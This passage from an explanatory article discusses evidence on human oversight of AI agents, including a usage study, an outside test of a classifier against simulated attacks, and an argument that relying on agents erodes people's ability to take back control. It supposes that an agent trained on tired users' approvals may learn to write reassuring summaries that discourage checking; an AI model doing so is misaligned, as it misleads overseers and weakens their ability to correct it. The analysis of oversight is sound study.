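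Companies also often use their own models to classify the data. Claude produced the labels in Anthropic's usage study, because privacy rules kept researchers from reading the underlying conversations. It sometimes labelled actions as involving a human when they didn't, so the study's estimate that 73 per cent of actions had a human in the loop is probably too high. The researchers also couldn't always tell real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions appeared to be security evaluations.

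The usage figures do not measure whether a transfer of control improved the result. The study counts an interruption that rescues a project the same way as one that spoils good work.

Outside testers can make company evidence more reliable. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, gave Anthropic a set of simulated attacks that had got past its classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it with other attacks that Anthropic had never seen and so couldn't have tuned it to catch. The new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed. But Anthropic published the results itself, and the classifier's success rate against simulated attacks may not match its rate in ordinary use.

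### Whether supervisors lose the ability to take over

Most plans for safe agents assume that a person can take back control when necessary. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents gradually undermines this ability. Their argument has four steps:

1. To oversee an agent well, a person needs to follow what it is doing, judge it critically and understand the work.
2. People keep these abilities by using them, and an agent takes over the tasks in which they would do so.
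3. As agents become more reliable, people practise less and pay less attention.
4. People are therefore least prepared in the rare cases where the agent fails and they most need to intervene.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the agents worse. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write reassuring summaries that discourage close checking.

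Developers who supervise coding agents use shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Some report feeling distant from code they are supposed to review. In an early study of essay writing, people who used a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. Other research links extended use of automation to weaker vigilance and loss of skill.

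This evidence makes the concern plausible, but much of it is indirect. Their position paper contains no new experiment. Weaker brain connectivity while someone writes an essay with help doesn't show that they would write worse without it later, and writing an essay is very different from stopping a faulty agent. Self-reports can't establish how much ability people have lost. The usage study gives some reason for doubt, since experienced users interrupted more often than new ones, but it didn't measure whether they could have done the work themselves.

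Fatigue and loss of skill are separate problems. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, probably because they were tired or bored, as they could hardly have forgotten in a few hours how to recognise one. A break might have restored their attention. A developer who has written no code for a year may be unable to repair an agent's mistake even when well rested.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both problems. Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks help with fatigue. People can preserve their skills by regularly doing the work without AI. Dana, for example, might route the robots by hand for one shift a month. Employers can also plant known errors in an agent's output to check whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers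 could misuse the results to judge staff performance.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while the work is under way. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

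To test the claim more directly, researchers could randomly assign developers to work with or without agents for several months, then ask all of them to take over a project that an agent had damaged, without using AI. If those who had used agents took longer to find the fault, even after a rest, that would be good evidence of lost skill.
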